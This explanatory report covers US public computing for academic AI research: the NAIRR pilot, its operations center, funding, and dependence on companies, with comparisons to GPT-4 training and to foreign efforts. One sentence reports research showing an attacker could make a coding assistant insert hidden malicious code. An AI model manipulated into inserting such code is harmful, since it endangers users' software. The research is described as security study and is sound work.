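On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also found that earlier human work on which the proof rests had not received proper credit. Checking a proof's logic by computer does not show whether it credits its sources.

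In September, a dispute arose over unpublished work after an internal OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and asked whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, university researchers will have to choose between using the best tools and keeping control of their ideas.

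Mathematicians had already warned about these problems in June, when an international group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration's list of risks includes missing attribution and dependence on closed tools, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

OpenAI's work shows that companies will do basic research, but mathematics is an easy test of their independence because a theorem about fluids does not threaten an AI company's business. The panel was also worried about research that does threaten the business.

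### The Google dispute

The panel's example was a conflict at Google over a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, co-wrote it. In late 2020, Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru left in December. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct.

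*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* still came out in March 2021, with Emily Bender of the University of Washington as first author. Besiroglu and colleagues argued that cases like this show the value of independent academics, particularly those with tenure. The dispute has less to do with compute than with whether employers let researchers publish, since the paper mainly reviewed existing research and did not require training a large model.

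### Whether less compute means less scrutiny

Besiroglu and colleagues argued that the high compute needs of the largest AI models limit outside scrutiny of them. Companies build most of these models because few others can afford to, and they have commercial reasons to keep models, code and data private, which prevents outsiders from testing them thoroughly. The companies test their own models, but perhaps not enough, because customers and regulators struggle to judge the risks, some harms fall on society at large, and being first to market is profitable. Academics have more freedom to publish unflattering results, so the field gets less scrutiny when they lose access to the models.

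The evidence for the step about secrecy is weak. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that all-academic teams released their code 81 percent of the time and company teams about 49 percent, though the true figure for companies could be anywhere from about 19 to 80 percent. In a much larger set of computer-vision papers, Kotseruba and colleagues found about the same rate of code release with and without industry authors. Companies' growing secrecy about their leading models since then is better evidence for the argument than the 94 papers are.

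The opposing view is that universities and companies can divide the work. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), by Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, described industry as driven mostly by practical, near-term solutions and academia as the place for many fundamental, long-term questions. It said neither could produce the next generation of AI alone. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), by Patel, Rexford and colleagues, described benefits of professors holding joint appointments at companies, where they could work on bigger problems and bring academic values, including ethics, into product development.

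Research since then has strengthened this case by showing that much valuable work needs little compute. Stanford HAI reported that MSAPairformer, a protein model with only 111 million parameters, beat earlier leading methods on a standard test. GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one nearly 200 times its size. Researchers trained Merlin, a model that interprets CT scans, on a single GPU. Collaborations between sectors produced most of the large general-purpose models for science.

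Academics can also study models that companies have paid to train. Google's language model BERT, released in 2018, became a standard subject of research. By 2021, 65 NeurIPS papers, or about 3 percent of the total, studied or experimented with BERT and its relatives. The open-weight models that academics can study in 2026 are far more capable. Besiroglu and colleagues accepted that the two sectors have complementary strengths, since companies can observe how a model behaves with large numbers of users.

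Both sides can therefore agree that universities do useful work without the largest computers, but they differ on whether the public learns enough from that work about the closed models many people use. One test is whether findings from open models also hold for closed ones. Researchers can compare how the models behave by running the same experiment on both, but they need the company's help to study a closed model's internal workings. Another test is whether outside evaluations match the results developers report. Gil, now co-chair of the AI Index, and her co-chair Raymond Perrault wrote in the 2026 edition that independent testing did not always confirm developers' results. Outsiders can therefore catch errors without matching a company's budget.

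Besiroglu and colleagues recommended structured access, in which a company lets approved researchers study a model in controlled conditions, and third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor tests a developer's claims about safety, privacy or fairness. Both depend more on access than on compute. They also called for public computing resources, with priority for research that companies are likely to neglect. These resources would let universities train and examine more models of their own, but would not open a company's closed model to inspection.

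## Public computing for researchers: NAIRR from proposal to operations center

As an example of a public remedy, the 2021 panel cited the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposal to give researchers shared data and large-scale computing. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress, recommended it in March 2021. Academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford were already campaigning for a national research cloud, as Tech Brew (2025) reported.

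In 2020, Congress provided for a task force to plan NAIRR. Its final report, in January 2023, put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. The CREATE AI Act, a bill that would establish NAIRR in law, contains the same figure. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) contrasted it with the more than $27 billion that technology companies invested in AI in 2023 alone.

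The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of academic research, started NAIRR without that money. In January 2024 it launched a two-year pilot with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits (Stanford Research Computing, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*). The first call for proposals favored work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (Dillon, 2024). By early 2026 the pilot had 13 partner agencies and 28 private contributors.

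### What the pilot offers

The pilot mostly gives researchers time on computers that universities and national laboratories already run with federal support. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five systems with a combined 1,360 H100-class GPUs, nearly half of them in Vista at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It also lists machines with older GPUs or experimental chips, and one secure system on which researchers can analyze confidential federal data.

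Companies contribute the rest. Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park offer cloud computing, OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to their models, and firms such as Hugging Face offer software. UIDP, an association for partnerships between universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. The two sums are hard to compare because NSF's figure probably leaves out most of what the government had already spent on the supercomputers, and the value of a donated service depends on the price the company sets.

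Researchers at US universities and nonprofits of any size may apply, and some companies may qualify. Most of the resources are open to noncitizens who work in the United States. The project must involve AI, and researchers must make the results openly available.

A newcomer can request a start-up project, which provides one resource for up to three months. Applicants fill in an online form and hear back within two weeks. Full projects last up to a year and require a three-page proposal. At least two reviewers consider whether the plan is feasible, whether the team has the experience to carry it out and whether the project needs NAIRR's resources. They also check the estimate of computing time, which applicants should base on tests or earlier work. A committee then matches successful proposals with machines and services. The process can take three months, plus up to three weeks to set up access.

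Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, gave applicants an example of a good request. In it, a team plans 200 training runs of about 500 hours each on one Nvidia A100 GPU, for a total of 100,000 GPU-hours. The team requests 50,000 GPU-hours on a machine at Purdue University for half of this work. It plans to do the other half in 25,000 hours on specialized Intel chips, which it apparently expects to be twice as fast.

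Another example of a good request is for about $16,000 worth of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o over a year, for a public data service with a million monthly users. A course with 150 students would need 3,000 GPU-hours for final projects. A less successful example is for 18,000 hours on computers with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, with no explanation of how its much smaller experiments add up to that total. The requested machine, Lonestar6, has 48 A100s for NAIRR, so the project would have occupied all of them for two months.

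These are teaching examples, not averages, but they show that NAIRR can help with the kind of project the 2021 panel described. The team behind LISA, the language model in the panel's cost example, used about 240,000 GPU-hours on chips that were several times slower than an A100. The 100,000 A100-hours in the first request are probably more computing than the entire LISA project used.

### Who has used it

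NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in every state, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's figure for the same period, about 900, included educators as well as research teams.

Some of the projects study the weaknesses of AI systems. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed how an attacker could make a coding assistant insert hidden malicious code. At Cornell, a start-up project tested whether AI could tie and untie knots in a simulated rope. The models did well on simple knots and worse on complicated ones, and the team presented the work at NeurIPS. Northeastern University is building the National Deep Inference Fabric, which will let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models. This could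 help groups that can download an open-weight model but lack the hardware to run it.

NAIRR seems better suited to reducing the inequality among universities that Ahmed and Wahed measured than to closing the gap with companies. A professor at a small college can now use the same H100s as one at Stanford. But an applicant needs enough experience to run a test and estimate the computing time, which favors groups that already do this work. The start-up projects should help groups without that experience.

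The official counts don't show how many people applied or how much computing each project received, so they don't measure unmet demand. The pilot's rules, however, contain signs of scarcity. If an approved project needs more time than its chosen machine has available, the pilot moves it to other machines that can meet the need "to the extent possible," according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The matching committee can also reduce the amount of time.

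### NAIRR and GPT-4

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for about 100 days, or about 60 million GPU-hours (25,000 × 100 × 24). The table compares this with NAIRR's resources. It counts an hour on an H100 as two hours on an A100, the speedup in Michael and Middelkoop's first example.

| Computing | Equivalent A100-hours | Fraction of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| The model request for 200 training runs | 100,000 | 1/600 |
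| Voltage Park's donation of one million H100-hours | 2 million | 1/30 |
| All 1,360 H100-class GPUs, running nonstop for a year | 24 million | 2/5 |
| GPT-4's training | 60 million | 1 |

NSF announced the Voltage Park donation, which was for the whole country, as a significant addition to the pilot. Even all the H100-class GPUs together would need two and a half years to repeat GPT-4's training, or about two years with the older A100s added. In practice, nobody could combine the machines this way, because they are at five sites and a large training run needs its chips close together with fast connections. Some of the machines also serve researchers outside NAIRR. Vista, the largest of the five, would need more than five and a half years on its own.

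GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before the pilot began. If the compute for leading models kept growing fourfold a year, a leading model in March 2026 would have taken 64 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 160 years on all of the H100-class GPUs. By the AI Index's estimate, the world's AI computing capacity is more than 12,000 times that of NAIRR's 1,360 GPUs.

More money would have narrowed the gap with GPT-4. Stanford University put the price of an A100 at $10,000, so OpenAI's 25,000 chips would have cost $250 million. The rest of the hardware would have brought the total to at least a few hundred million dollars. One year of the task force's proposed budget might have paid for a machine of that size. But a program supporting hundreds of research teams would have had good reason not to spend the money on a single model, and many kinds of academic research don't need a frontier-scale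 training run.

### The operations center

NSF had planned to end the pilot in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. Instead, the agency kept it going and sought an organization to turn it into a lasting program. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had supported NAIRR.

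On September 1, 2026, NSF announced the NAIRR Operations Center (NAIRR-OC). The five-year, $35 million award went to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run NAIRR-OC with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026), NAIRR-OC will build a single website where researchers can find and request resources. It will also coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that provide them, train and support users, and gather feedback.

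These services matter because NAIRR's resources are scattered across many machines and companies, each with its own rules and software. But the $35 million award pays mainly for staff and services, not chips. It comes to $7 million a year, less than 2 percent of the annual budget the task force proposed. Spending all of it on A100s at $10,000 each would buy 3,500 and leave nothing for the buildings, networks or electricity to run them.

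New computing capacity will have to come from elsewhere. One source may be the NSF's $100 million program for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which brings together local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs.

### Congress has not put NAIRR into law

As of December 2026, NAIRR still has no law of its own. In the previous Congress, committees in both chambers approved versions of the CREATE AI Act, but neither version became law. The House Science Committee approved its version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024).

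Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the House bill in March 2025. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a Senate version on April 29, 2026, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). On June 25, the House Science Committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to 0, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

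The bill's main obstacle seems to be the need for a larger package to carry it, rather than opposition. The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, predicted in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill would need to be part of such a package to pass. Obernolte has since put NAIRR into a draft AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That could give NAIRR a better chance, but the draft would override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious than giving researchers computing time.

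Authorizing NAIRR wouldn't by itself provide the $2.6 billion, because Congress authorizes and funds programs in separate laws. Congress can also fund NAIRR without a law establishing it. MacKenzie reported in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that a fiscal 2026 spending bill the House passed included $30 million for NAIRR, about 7 percent of the task force's yearly figure. CRA warned that if Congress established NAIRR but didn't fund it, NSF would have to take the money from its other programs.

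### Dependence on the companies

In 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study the social effects of technology, warned that building NAIRR on commercial clouds could strengthen the large technology companies it was supposed to counterbalance. The government would become a bigger customer of those companies, and researchers would rely more on their products.

The pilot has avoided part of this problem by using public supercomputers and accepting donations. But companies can withdraw a donation more easily than a service they have sold under contract. The cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause" in September 2025 and again in January 2026, possibly because researchers had used up what the companies had offered. Whatever the reason, a team that had built its software around one of those services could not count on getting more of it through NAIRR.

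Companies also help allocate resources, since the matching committee includes representatives of every organization that provides them. Applicants can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from its non-government partners, but only if they request only government-funded resources. A researcher who wants free access to OpenAI's models through NAIRR to look for their faults therefore can't hide the plan from the pilot's private partners. This makes NAIRR less suitable for the independent scrutiny that the 2021 panel wanted, though it doesn't mean that companies have blocked projects critical of them.

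NSF replies that the partnership gives academics state-of-the-art tools that the government could not provide alone, and produces results faster than a single company or agency could. Other supporters emphasize what would happen without NAIRR. Obernolte told his committee that, as the cost of computing rises, advanced research might take place only "behind closed doors by large companies." Julia Stoyanovich, director of the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, told a House hearing that the United States "simply cannot compete against China" without NAIRR, according to NYU Tandon's *NAIRR ‘Essential’ to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*.

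These are good reasons to provide public computing, but they don't show that the companies have to supply it. CRA, which followed the bill on behalf of researchers, thought private donations were unlikely to make up for missing federal money. NAIRR could also spend federal money on commercial clouds, so federal funding would address the critics' concerns only if it went to public machines.

### Concentrating public resources

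NAIRR divides its computing among hundreds of projects. Other public efforts have put far more into a single model. NSF is giving $75 million to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit behind OLMo, will develop fully open models for science. NSF's share is more than twice the award for the operations center, and NSF said that Nvidia would contribute another $77 million. The project should produce models that any scientist can inspect and adapt, although it relies on Nvidia for half of its support.

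Switzerland has gone further with Apertus, a language model that the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, and published its parameters, training code and data preparation methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If OpenAI's A100 chips averaged a third of their maximum speed of about 312 trillion operations a second, GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Apertus took a little more than a quarter as many.

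Apertus was well behind the best company models when it came out, two and a half years after GPT-4. But it shows that public institutions can train a large model from scratch if they give one project enough time on a single machine. Few other researchers could use the chips Apertus was trained on while the training ran.

The United Kingdom built a larger machine than any in NAIRR, but it too divides the machine's time among many users. Isambard-AI, which opened fully at the University of Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips of the same type as Vista's, four times as many as NAIRR's five H100-class systems combined. By the same conversion as before, it would need under eight months to match the computing used to train GPT-4. It belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the British counterpart of NAIRR. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, says that it offers small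 AIRR projects up to 10,000 GPU-hours and that a program for larger projects offered between 50,000 and 150,000, to use within six months. The upper limit equals about 28 hours on the whole of Isambard-AI. On that machine's chips, it would provide about three times as much computing as the model request for 200 training runs.
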